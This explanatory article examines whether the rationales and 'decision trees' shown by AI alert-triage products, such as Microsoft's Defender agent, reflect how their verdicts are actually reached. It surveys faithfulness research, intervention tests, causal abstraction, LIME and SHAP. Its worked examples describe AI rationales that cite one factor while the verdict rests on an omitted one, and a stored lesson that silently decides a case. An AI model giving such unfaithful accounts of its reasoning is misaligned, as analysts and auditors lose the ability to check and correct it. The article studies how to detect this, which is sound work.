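# Do the explanations shown by AI security products reveal how they decide?

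## How an AI triage product reaches a verdict and what it shows the analyst

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers, accounts and networks and responds to signs of attack. Much of its work arrives as alerts, which are automatic notices that a sign-in, file, running program or email matches a suspicious pattern. Alert triage is the first look at each alert to decide whether it is a real threat or a false alarm. Security vendors now sell AI products that do this triage. They give each alert a verdict, such as malicious or not malicious, and display a rationale beside it, in sentences and sometimes as a diagram of steps. Analysts use the rationale to decide whether to accept the verdict. Managers and auditors may read it months later as the account of why the team closed a case.

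Whether a displayed rationale gives the actual cause of the verdict is a separate question from whether it helps analysts understand the system better or make better decisions. An analyst can find the right log entry by following an inaccurate reason, and may not read an accurate one if it is forty steps long.

Microsoft documents its triage agent for the Defender security suite in some detail. It introduced the product in March 2025 as the Phishing Triage Agent and made it generally available that November. In March 2026, Microsoft renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to some identity and cloud alerts, though that added coverage is still in preview.

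### Verdicts and their errors

A triage system that marks something harmless as an attack has produced a false positive, which costs analysts time. One that marks an attack as harmless has produced a false negative, which can cost the organization a breach. Two ratios express how often each happens:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

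Precision is the share of the system's malicious verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of real attacks that it catches.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails as suspicious, and 80 of them are real phishing, fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or money or to install harmful software. An agent marks 90 of the emails as malicious and is right about 72. Its precision is 72/90, or 80%, and its recall is 72/80, or 90%. Its overall accuracy is 97.4%, but a product that closed every report unread would still score 92%, because 920 of the emails are harmless. The eight attacks the agent missed are among the 910 reports it closed, so a supervisor who rereads a random 100 of those should expect to find fewer than one.

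The proportions in this example are realistic. In most organizations, more than 90% of reported emails turn out to be harmless, according to the Microsoft Defender blog post *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025).

The label "False Positive" in Microsoft's portal is easy to misread. The agent applies it to harmless alerts, meaning that whoever or whatever raised the alert was wrong. When the agent applies it to a real attack, the agent has made a false negative.

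Readers cannot always work out precision and recall from vendors' published figures. At the November 2025 release, Microsoft said the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts and improved verdict accuracy by 77%, but neither figure is a measure of precision or recall. A randomized trial with analysts has also tested the agent.

### Classifiers and agents

Two kinds of AI system do this work. The older is a classifier trained on features. It reduces each alert to a fixed list of measurements, such as the age of the sender's domain or the number of links in the message, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters until its scores fit the labels on past alerts. One of the simplest, logistic regression, computes

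score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where each x is a feature value, each w is the weight that training gave to that feature, and b is a constant. The product calls the alert malicious when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and usually lowers precision.

In a model this small, anyone with access to the weights can read the causal basis of a verdict, meaning the inputs and internal computation that actually produced it. Larger classifiers combine hundreds of decision rules or many layers of artificial neurons, which nobody can read directly. For these, vendors and researchers use feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input feature contributed to the output.

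The newer products are agents built on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The surrounding software gives the model the alert, instructions and a list of tools, such as a log search or a reputation lookup. When the model writes a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model writes a verdict.

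Such an agent's verdict can depend on anything in the accumulated text and on billions of model parameters, none of which is labeled with a name like "sender reputation". The same model can also write a paragraph explaining the verdict, but it generates that paragraph by the same process, and nothing in the process guarantees that the paragraph describes the computation behind the verdict.

The two designs can also be combined. For example, an agent may call a link-checking tool that is itself a classifier, in which case the agent receives a score without reasons.

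### One reported email in Microsoft's agent

When an employee reports an odd message with the report button in Outlook, Defender creates an alert named "Email reported by user as malware or phish", which automatically starts the Security Alert Triage Agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, the case file that contains the alert. The agent has its own identity, with permission to read the message and change the alert's status.

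Then it examines the email. According to cristinadagamah's announcement, the language model assesses the message's wording and apparent intent, and the run also includes URL analysis and a sandbox for attachments. A sandbox is an isolated environment that opens a file and records what happens, such as a document starting a hidden download. Microsoft's earlier documentation of the Phishing Triage Agent also lists screenshot analysis, threat-intelligence feeds, and searches across the customer's other security data. Microsoft presents these tools as current examples and does not say that every email passes through all of them.

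The order of the steps matters for any explanation, and Microsoft's own accounts of it differ slightly. *Phishing Triage Agent in Defender XDR* (Jacques_GuibertDeBruet, 2025), written by a Microsoft trainer, gives a five-step outline in which the agent classifies the message first and then enriches the incident with threat intelligence. If the agent worked in exactly that order, threat intelligence could appear in the rationale without having affected the classification. The outline is probably a simplification. In the main documentation, the agent takes its steps before it reaches a classification.

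The agent typically delivers its verdict within 15 minutes of detection. If it judges an alert malicious, it labels the alert a True Positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. Defender's automated investigation feature also uses the agent's output to look for similar threats and propose remedies for analysts to approve. If the agent judges an alert benign, it labels the alert a False Positive and resolves it, so people see the verdict only if they look for it. These benign verdicts include any attacks the agent misses, and they make up more than nine-tenths of the total if the agent's verdicts follow cristinadagamah's figure.

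An analyst who opens the incident sees a summary card in a side panel. The card gives the verdict in plain language, along with what Microsoft calls "key pieces of incriminating evidence that informed the decision". Microsoft's word "informed" implies that this evidence helped produce the verdict. For either kind of verdict, the summary cites factors such as the sender's reputation, the content of the message and the behavior of the attachment.

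The "View agent activity" link on the card opens the steps behind the classification, and the agent's own page shows the full workflow as a diagram, the visual reasoning trace. According to cristinadagamah, each phase of the trace is a card that an analyst can expand to see the signals analyzed, the evidence collected and the logic applied.

Analysts who disagree can change the classification and write down why. By default, the comment goes into an audit record and has no other effect. If the analyst chooses to use it to teach the agent, the agent turns the comment into a "lesson", shows a preview, and checks it for relevance and for conflict with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent keeps it in memory and applies it to similar messages as supporting evidence. This process works only for email and collaboration alerts, and each alert allows one round of feedback.

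Stored lessons make later verdicts harder to explain. Microsoft's general FAQ on Security Copilot agents includes the example of an analyst who tells the agent that emails from hrtools.com come from a training vendor and should not be flagged unless the link leads to malware. If an attacker took over a mailbox at that vendor and asked staff to reply with their passwords, the agent might close the report because of the lesson, while the card mentioned a reputable sender and the absence of a harmful attachment. The card could be accurate and still omit the reason for the verdict. Microsoft does not say in the agent's documentation whether the card names the lessons the agent applied.

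### Three layers of a display

A screen of this kind mixes material of different standing, and it helps to separate it into layers:

- The action log is the record of which tools and queries actually ran and what they returned.
- The evidence retrieved is the part of those results that the product puts forward as bearing on the case.
- The stated reason is the sentence, or the arrow in a diagram, that links the evidence to the verdict.

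Vega's *No Black Boxes* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells an investigation agent, contains a worked example that shows the difference. The alert reports a successful sign-in after several failures of multi-factor authentication (MFA), an extra check beyond the password. The agent searches the logs of Okta, a service that manages sign-ins, to identify the user, then counts that user's past sign-ins by address, city and country. The results include ten failed MFA attempts from Romania, then two successful ones from Israel, with no earlier history from either place. These results lead the agent to hypothesize a coordinated MFA bypass.

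The search text is part of the action log, and an analyst can rerun the search. The counts and countries are evidence that the analyst can check against the raw records. "Coordinated MFA bypass" is an interpretation that doesn't appear in any record. An employee using a VPN with exits in several countries could produce much the same records.

Seeing the queries helps the analyst a good deal. Later in Vega's example, the agent searches Amazon's record of cloud activity for events that involve the user's name or come from a suspicious address. Because of the "or", the results can include the user's ordinary work. An analyst who sees the query can notice this and check whether the new access key that the agent reports really came from the suspicious address. An analyst who sees only the summary would have no reason to check.

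Even when the log is complete and correct, the evidence given as the reason for a verdict may be too weak to support it, or may not be what led the system to it. A competent analyst can judge the first problem from the screen, but not the second.

Two agents could run identical queries on the sign-in alert and get identical results. Agent A gives weight to the change of country. Agent B calls almost any alert malicious if the title mentions failed MFA attempts, even if every attempt came from the user's home town. Both would produce the same log and evidence, and both could produce the same sentence about Romania and Israel. An analyst would want to treat the two agents very differently the next time an employee mistypes a code at home, but can't tell from the display which one is running.

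The same gap exists for individual steps. A log entry for the attachment sandbox shows that the sandbox ran, but not whether its result affected the verdict. The model may also have relied on things that no tool returned, such as the vendor's instructions, the wording of the alert or associations from its training. A log of tool calls does not record how much weight the model gave to any of these. The degree to which an explanation matches the causal basis of a decision is called faithfulness. Testing for it requires an intervention, such as changing the country in the sign-in records and running the agent again.

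### What other vendors say they display

Vendors usually present all the layers together and call this transparency. Vega says analysts can inspect the questions its agent asked, the queries it executed, the evidence it collected and the reasoning behind each step. Its post describes an overview tab with the verdict, a confidence level and key findings, and an investigation tab formatted as a notebook of queries and result tables.

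Kohgadai (2025), in *Why Explainability of AI SOC Analyst Platforms is Important*, makes similar claims for the product of Prophet Security, where he directs product marketing. He says an explainable product cites the alerts and events it investigated, shows which questions it asked and why, summarizes its reasoning in natural language, and maps its logic to frameworks like MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. He suggests that buyers check whether the platform shows the evidence the AI reviewed, whether a reader can follow the logic step by step, and whether an auditor can review the explanation later. These are sensible checks, but Agent B could pass all of them.

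Neither Vega nor Kohgadai reports a test in which someone changed the evidence and checked whether the verdict changed. Their descriptions are good evidence of what appears on the screen, but their claims that the displayed reasoning drove the verdict are sellers' assertions.

In November 2026, Elastic, which makes software for searching and monitoring logs, announced AlertZero, a set of triage and investigation agents. Each agent proposes an action, such as closing a false positive or isolating a machine, and provides supporting evidence, according to Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026). Depending on the agent, customers can require approval for every action or let selected actions run first and review them afterwards. When an analyst approves an action, it runs with that analyst's privileges and the system records it as the analyst's own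 decision. The analyst is therefore responsible for a decision based on whatever the product displays.

### The "decision tree" and where it comes from

Microsoft goes further than these vendors by making a claim about the form of the decision. It states in its current documentation that the agent's decisions, reasoning and actions are "transparently documented as a decision tree within Defender". In the 2026 announcement *Security Copilot in Defender*, cristinadagamah writes that "visual decision graphs show how each conclusion was reached". Yet in a 2025 announcement, the same author distinguishes the agent from systems "based on static rules or pre-coded logic".

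In computer science, a decision tree is a set of branching tests that end in verdicts. For example, a tree might test whether the sender's domain is less than thirty days old and, if it is, whether the link leads to a login form. The tree exists before the alert arrives, and the system decides by following it, so a drawing of the path taken is a full account of the decision. The branches not taken show what would have happened if the domain had been older. Microsoft contrasts its agent with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) products, which typically run predefined, rule-based workflows. "Decision tree" could be a literal description of a product of that type.

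An agent without pre-coded logic has no such tree, so Microsoft must be using the phrase more loosely, perhaps to mean a chart of what the agent did with one particular email. Such a chart would show only the steps the agent took, so a reader could not use it to predict the verdict on a slightly different message.

Microsoft's two statements could both be true if developers fixed the sequence of stages in ordinary code and left the judgement inside each stage to the language model. On its general page about Security Copilot agents, Microsoft says that each agent runs either on its developer's code or on a mixture of code and instructions to a language model. It does not say which the phishing agent uses. If the stages are fixed, the boxes and arrows show the program's real structure, but not what the model does inside each box, which the verdict depends on.

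How the product makes the diagram determines what an analyst can infer from it. If software records each step as it runs, the diagram is good evidence that the steps happened and in what order. If the model writes a note at each step and the software passes that note on to later steps, the note may have influenced the verdict. If a model writes the diagram's text after the verdict, that text cannot have influenced the verdict and is at best an accurate reconstruction of how the product reached it.

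No public document appears to state which of these Microsoft does. The closest evidence is the general page's description of the "node map". Each node shows the title of the skill the agent used at that step, its completion status, its duration and a timestamp. Software ordinarily records durations and timestamps during a run, so the basic outline of the map is probably a genuine record. But Microsoft warns on the same page that the map does not give an in-depth summary of what the agent did at each node, and advises users to infer a step's purpose from its title. One sample title, "SummarizeFindingAgent", suggests that at least some of these agents have a separate step for writing summaries, but it is weak evidence about the phishing agent in particular.

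The passage may also be out of date, since the page covers Security Copilot agents in general and dates from their preview. It still warns that users get no summary of how an agent has interpreted their feedback, although the triage agent now provides one. A node map of titles and times also has less detail than the expandable cards in cristinadagamah's announcement, which include the "logic applied" at each phase. An analyst looking for the reason behind a verdict would read that "logic applied" text first, but Microsoft does not explain where it comes from.

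Microsoft says it also records the agent's decisions, reasoning and actions in the audit logs of Purview, its compliance product. These logs can show what text the agent produced and when, but not whether that text correctly describes how the agent reached its verdict.

The material Microsoft has published since May 2026 does not fill the gap. In June, Microsoft (2026) listed a "reasoning trace" and a confidence score on its product roadmap as in development for a related agent that triages alerts about possible leaks of sensitive data. In November, the company released Microsoft Perception, a platform of security agents, and Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists an Alert Triage Agent among those now generally available. Microsoft (2026) says in its announcement that this agent can triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical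 Defender queue and explains its reasoning so that analysts can quickly review the evidence. The announcement's passage on triage does not mention how the agent composes the explanation.

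## What makes a displayed rationale faithful, and how to test it

Outsiders can test whether a product's explanations are faithful even when the vendor does not disclose how the product composes them. To do so, they have to distinguish faithfulness from whether the explanation is convincing and whether the verdict is correct, both of which are easier to observe.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

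Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a system whose explanations come from a separate component trained on explanations that people wrote. That component learns to produce what a person might have said, and nothing in its training ties the text to the model's decision.

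A rationale can be correct without being faithful. Suppose an agent correctly marks a phishing email as malicious, and the card beside it cites a link to a counterfeit login page. The email does contain that link, but the agent reacted to the word "payroll" in the subject line and would have given the same verdict without the link. The card is unfaithful, but an analyst has no reason to doubt it because everything on it is true of the email. The agent may then miss the next email with such a link if that email doesn't mention payroll.

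Suppose a supplier that has just changed its name sends a genuine invoice from a domain it registered twelve days ago. The agent marks the invoice as malicious and cites the domain's age. This time the verdict is wrong, but the explanation is faithful, because the agent would have closed the report if the domain had been older. The explanation is also useful. An analyst who knows about the name change can correct the verdict in seconds, and whoever maintains the agent learns that it gives domain age too much weight. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the reasoning that language models write out, which can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong.

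A small phishing experiment shows that a model can score high on faithfulness and still miss most phishing emails, or score low and catch most of them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) estimated how much each word of an email influenced a model's verdict and how much it influenced the model's explanation. They then scored how closely the two patterns agreed, with 1 meaning full agreement. Two of Meta's Llama models scored above 0.95 on phishing emails but recognized only 40% and 30% of them. A third model, WizardLM-2, scored 0.12 and recognized 80%. The exact figures mean little because the experiment used only 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails, and the models were small and are now old. The score also compares patterns of influence and ignores what the explanation says,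 so even a very high score does not establish that the stated reason is true.

Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because it only requires readers' judgments. *APOLLO* (Desolda, 2024) describes a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect phishing emails and write warnings about them. Twenty people compared its warnings with a handwritten one and with those in the Chrome, Firefox and Edge browsers. The results suggest that readers can find GPT-4o's warnings easier to understand and more trustworthy. That is a good reason to prefer them as warnings, but it is not evidence of whether they give the grounds on which GPT-4o classified the email.

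Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can never be evidence of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from users' better decisions. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

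### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. Its conditions are for chain of thought, the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer, but they also apply to a triage card with little change.

Each step in the reasoning must be causally relevant. A statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. A card that cites a failed check of the sender's identity meets this condition only if changing the result to a pass would affect the agent's assessment.

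Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine a model adding the sides of a triangle when its prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may work through the correct steps and then copy 32 as its answer without mentioning the hint. A triage card fails in the same way if a stored lesson determines the verdict but the card cites only the sender and the attachment, as in the hrtools.com case.

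To be complete, an explanation must disclose every critical cause, but it need not describe every internal computation. A card may leave out dozens of weak signals that each moved the score by a hundredth, as long as it includes any result that would have reversed the verdict had it come out differently.

A rationale is sound if its reasoning meets the standards of the field. On a triage card, this means the evidence has to justify the verdict. At a company with offices on three continents, for example, "Sent at 3 a.m." does not justify calling a message malicious.

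Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues write that it is not a strict requirement for faithfulness, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then contradict this by describing all four conditions as jointly necessary. The example of the supplier's invoice supports not requiring soundness. The card accurately reported a poor inference, and an explanation that made the inference look better would have been less faithful. It makes more sense to use soundness to judge the decision and the other three conditions to judge the explanation.

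### A worked phishing example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent scores each reported email from 0 to 1 and calls it malicious at 0.5 or above. One email scores 0.94, and its card reads: "The message pressures the recipient to act within 24 hours, a common phishing tactic." The agent also looked up the sender's reputation and found that the domain had appeared in earlier phishing campaigns, but the card does not mention this.

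A tester runs the agent again on two altered versions of the case and changes nothing else.

| What the agent receives | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The complete case | 0.94 | Malicious |
| Without the urgent wording | 0.93 | Malicious |
| Without the sender-reputation result | 0.31 | Not malicious |

Removing the urgent wording that the card gives as its reason lowers the score by 0.01, while removing the result that the card omits lowers it by 0.63 and reverses the verdict. The card therefore fails on causal relevance, because the wording hardly mattered, and on causal dependence, because the verdict depended on the omitted result. Leaving out that result also makes the card fail on completeness. An analyst could not have found these failures on the screen, since the message is urgent and urgency is a common phishing tactic.

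*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this general procedure for chain of thought. The tester changes the factor in the input that the reasoning presented as decisive, then checks whether the model's behavior changes as the reasoning implies.

If an analyst believed this card, they would make bad predictions about the agent's decisions on later emails. If an attacker took over a mailbox with a clean record and sent an urgent message, the analyst would expect the agent to catch it, but the score of 0.31 suggests that the agent would close the report. A calm message from a notorious domain would probably score about 0.93, and the card gives the analyst no reason to expect that.

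Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A language model's computation is distributed over many components, and summarizing it in a few sentences always loses something, so an omission does not by itself show that the rest of the explanation is false. That would be a fair defense of the card if it cited the reputation result and left out the urgent wording, but it cites the wording and leaves out the reputation result.

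They also point out that a factor can affect the score through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. The bad reputation might have led the model to treat the urgent wording as more suspicious, which might have raised the score. But then deleting that wording should have lowered the score by more than 0.01, unless the model would have treated some other phrase as suspicious instead. In that case, the score depended little on the urgent wording, even though the rationale cited it.

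### Why removing one thing at a time can mislead

The table leaves open whether urgent wording matters to this agent when other evidence is missing. Suppose the tester removes both the wording and the reputation result, and the score falls to 0.05. The score was 0.31 with only the reputation result removed, so the wording adds 0.26 when that result is missing. When the result is present, the score is already near its ceiling and the wording can add very little. The tester can say that the wording made almost no difference to this verdict, given everything else in the case, but not that the agent disregards urgency.

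A second email, again with invented numbers, is a harder case. It has a link to a fake login page and an attachment that downloads malware, and the card cites both.

| What the agent receives | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The complete case | 0.97 | Malicious |
| Without the link result | 0.95 | Malicious |
| Without the attachment result | 0.94 | Malicious |
| Without both results | 0.12 | Not malicious |

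Each finding was enough on its own, so the card is right to cite both. A tester who only removes one finding at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered and that the card is unfaithful.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either one had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Testing only whether the outcome would have happened without a given factor therefore identifies no cause.

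In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. An agent that chooses its own tools could easily behave this way. It might check the link, find the counterfeit page and stop. When a tester blanks out the link result, the agent carries on, opens the attachment in the sandbox, finds malware and reaches the same verdict. The link result caused the original verdict, even though removing it didn't change the verdict. The second run's action log would contain an extra tool call, so testers should compare the logs as well as the verdicts.

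Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because a case with ten pieces of evidence has 1,023 possible combinations to remove, including 45 pairs. Mueller suggests searching through combinations step by step, and also adding suspected causes where they are absent. For the second email, a tester could insert the malicious attachment result into the record of a harmless message. If the score then passes 0.5, the attachment result is enough for that message to be judged malicious without the link.

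Mueller was writing about components inside neural networks. At the time, nobody had demonstrated strictly simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he expected that causes would more often add up, each having a measurable effect. Redundant evidence is more common, since a phishing email can easily have a bad sender, a bad link and a threatening tone. A threshold makes the problem worse, because a removal can lower the score sharply, from 0.97 to 0.60, and still leave the verdict as "malicious".

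### Practical limits of intervention tests

Changing an input can also create a case that the agent would never encounter in its work. Deleting a sentence may leave an email that makes no sense. The agent may treat a blank reputation result as a tool failure, for which it may have separate instructions. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for tests that delete or reword steps of a chain of thought. The answer may change because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, rather than because the step mattered. They regard distinguishing these two causes as an open challenge.

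It helps to use realistic substitutes, such as replacing "within 24 hours" with "by the end of the month", or the bad reputation result with one for an old and respectable domain. But a blank reputation result tests how the agent decides when it knows nothing about the sender, while a good one tests how it decides when it has grounds for trust, and the second might give 0.10 where the first gave 0.31. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this point about tests inside neural networks, where mild and severe swaps of internal values support different claims about the same explanation. A vendor who reports that its rationales "passed intervention testing" tells buyers little unless it also says what it changed.

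Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so the same email can get a different score on a second run. If an agent calls the original email malicious in 19 of 20 runs and the edited one in 17 of 20, the difference could easily be chance, but a drop to 3 of 20 almost certainly isn't. The tester also has to keep everything except the email constant, because a reputation service may update its records between runs, or an analyst may have taught the agent something new.

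The explanation varies too. Zaman and Srivastava propose a measure, faithful@k, for the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions a factor known to have changed the answer:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs in which the factor changed the answer, c is the number of those runs whose explanation mentions it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the reputation result changes the verdict in all 20 runs, and 4 of the 20 cards mention it. The probability that at least one card mentions it is 20% for a single card and 72% for five. Zaman and Srivastava take such a rise as a sign that the model was compressing its explanation, not misreporting its reasons. That may be right about the model, but an analyst who sees only one card still has just a 20% chance of seeing the reputation result mentioned.

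How much a test can reveal also depends on the tester's access. Nwadike and colleagues note that outside researchers cannot get the weights or internal activations (the values a model's units take as it processes an input) of many leading models. They recommend replaying logs of tool calls, which can expose a mismatch between what an agent reported and what it did, but not how much a tool's result influenced its decision. Barez and colleagues sort failures by what it takes to find them. An outsider can plant a misleading hint in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it, and a careful reader can spot steps that contradict each other. But when a model takes a shortcut and writes a coherent explanation that omits it, they think only access to the model's internals will reveal the shortcut.

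A customer of a triage product has limited means of testing this. The customer can report an edited email to the agent, but has no obvious way to blank out the reputation result, which comes from the vendor's service. The nearest substitute is to send the same text from a domain with a different history. If the product shows no score, the customer can see only reversals of the verdict. That would be enough to expose the card about urgent wording, but the customer would miss the effect of a reputation result whose removal lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.55 without changing the verdict.

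Even testers with full access have no agreed measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. One test checks whether an explanation mentions a planted hint. Another replaces the explanation with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava found that, in small open models, the same explanation can fail one test and pass the other.

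### How strict the standard should be

Researchers also disagree about what a faithful explanation has to match. On the most demanding view, it has to match the computation inside the system. The formal version is causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and a simpler one that people can read. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this relation as able to provide a "gold standard kind of interpretability". It holds when interventions on the simple model and the corresponding interventions on the detailed one have corresponding results:

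τ(L under ω(I)) = H under I

H is the simple model, such as a diagram on an analyst's screen, and L is the system. I is a change to one of the diagram's boxes, ω(I) is the corresponding change inside the system, and τ translates the system's internal state into the diagram's terms.

Suppose a diagram has two boxes, "sender suspicious" and "attachment harmful", and either one makes the verdict malicious. To test it with an interchange intervention, the tester runs the agent on email A, whose sender has a bad record, and on email B, which is harmless, then copies the activations that are supposed to represent the judgement of the sender from the first run into the second. If the diagram is right, the verdict on email B becomes malicious and the judgement of its attachment stays the same. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger,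 Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that gives the right output for every ordinary input but fails a test of this kind, because its internal values do not play the roles that a simple model of the network assigns to them.

Other writers think this asks for too much. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods that explain a complex model with a simpler one. Critics call the results rationalizations, because the simpler model runs a different algorithm and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent their subjects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, and people still use it to understand how pressure depends on temperature.

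The comparison only helps if the simplification leaves out the right things. *SIDEs* (2024) accepts that idealized explanations can succeed, but looks for a way to separate them from deceptive ones. It uses minimalism, the view in philosophy of science that a good idealization keeps the factors that make a difference and drops the others. It applies this standard to two common families of explanation method and concludes that they often fail. The card about urgent wording would fail by this standard too, because it drops the one factor that made a difference.

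Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than asking whether an explanation is faithful or not. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so somebody can always find an input on which the two diverge. A test of a triage product might give separate results for emails with links, emails with attachments and emails that contain only text.

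Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They define faithfulness as a correct causal abstraction but, citing Fleisher, accept an idealized causal model that leaves out most of the computation. People also misreport their own reasons, but Barez and colleagues deny that this makes their standard unfairly high. They argue that people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, and that people do not usually undergo training that might teach them to hide their reasons. Researchers may also inspect a model's internals in ways that would be wrong or impossible with a person. The first argument is weaker in a SOC, where an analyst can check much of a card against the logs, though not its claim about what caused the product's decision. Customers usually can't inspect the model's internals, though vendors can.

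A visual reasoning trace matches the system's internal computation only if every box corresponds to something identifiable in the system, either a stage of the program or a pattern of activations. Every arrow must represent a real influence, and a missing arrow must mean there is none. Changing the part of the system that a box represents must also change the later boxes in the way the diagram shows. Only someone with access to the code and the model could verify this.

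To be faithful, an idealized diagram would have to let an analyst predict what the agent would do with a new or altered email, and the vendor would have to state where those predictions stop working. The diagram's boxes would not have to match real steps in the agent's processing. Outsiders could test the predictions, but they would need pairs of emails that differ in one respect, including some pairs that get different verdicts and some that get the same verdict. Ordinary traffic would not be a good test because always guessing "not malicious" would score well.

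Testing predictions is enough to tell apart the two sign-in agents that produced identical displays. One reacts to a change of country, and the other to any mention of failed MFA attempts. If a tester moves all the sign-ins to the user's home town, a diagram based on the change of country predicts a harmless verdict, which only the first agent will give. A diagram that also matched the agent's internals would add some protection on untested inputs, which matters more in security than in most fields because attackers look for such inputs.

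The node map in Microsoft's general documentation would not meet either standard. It doesn't show what the agent would have concluded if a step had returned a different result, so there is no prediction to test. A vendor could add one by running the interventions itself and displaying the outcome. In the invented phishing case, the box for sender reputation would then read "Without this result: 0.31, not malicious."

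## Tests of feature-attribution explanations on security classifiers

A vendor has to rerun its system on an altered copy of the case to print "Without this result: 0.31" beside a verdict. Feature attribution automates this kind of testing for classifiers, the older type of triage system. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, run the classifier on many altered copies of an alert and condense the results into one number per feature. A product can show these numbers as a bar chart beside the alert, with features that push the score toward "malicious" on one side and those that push it toward "benign" on the other.

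Feature-attribution scores are calculated from the classifier's behavior, not from text a model wrote about itself, so there is good reason to expect them to be more faithful than a written rationale. Researchers have tested how faithful the scores are on detectors of malware, network attacks and flawed code.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME works with any classifier because it uses only the inputs and the resulting scores.

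To explain one alert, LIME makes many copies of it and switches off random features in each. For an email, that could mean deleting random words. The classifier scores every copy, and LIME fits a linear model, a weighted sum of the features, to those scores. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The bars on the chart show the linear model's weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

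Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the classifier's score, z′ records which features the copy keeps, and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of the score. Each copy is weighted by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features with a nonzero weight in the linear model, so that the chart stays short enough to read.

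"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. The paper suggests estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the user that estimate. Without it, the user can't tell from the chart whether the fit is good.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP's central idea from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Each player gets the average amount they add, over every order in which the players could have joined. In SHAP the features are the players and the classifier's score is the payout:

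φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value for feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. v(S) is the classifier's expected score given only the features in S.

Suppose a classifier scores a sign-in alert on three features: a country new for the user, several failed MFA attempts, and a new device. The classifier labels an alert malicious if it scores 0.5 or above. The scores below are invented.

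| What the classifier knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| New country | 0.30 |
| Failed MFA | 0.20 |
| New device | 0.10 |
| New country and failed MFA | 0.80 |
| New country and new device | 0.40 |
| Failed MFA and new device | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.90 |

With three features, the first bracket in the formula equals 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other features, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. The value for the new country is therefore

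1/3 (0.30 − 0.10) + 1/6 (0.80 − 0.20) + 1/6 (0.40 − 0.10) + 1/3 (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.30 for failed MFA and 0.05 for the new device. The three values and the starting score of 0.10 add up to the alert's score of 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have this property and two others. The first is that an absent feature gets no credit. The second is that a feature's value never falls when the model changes to give that feature an equal or larger effect.

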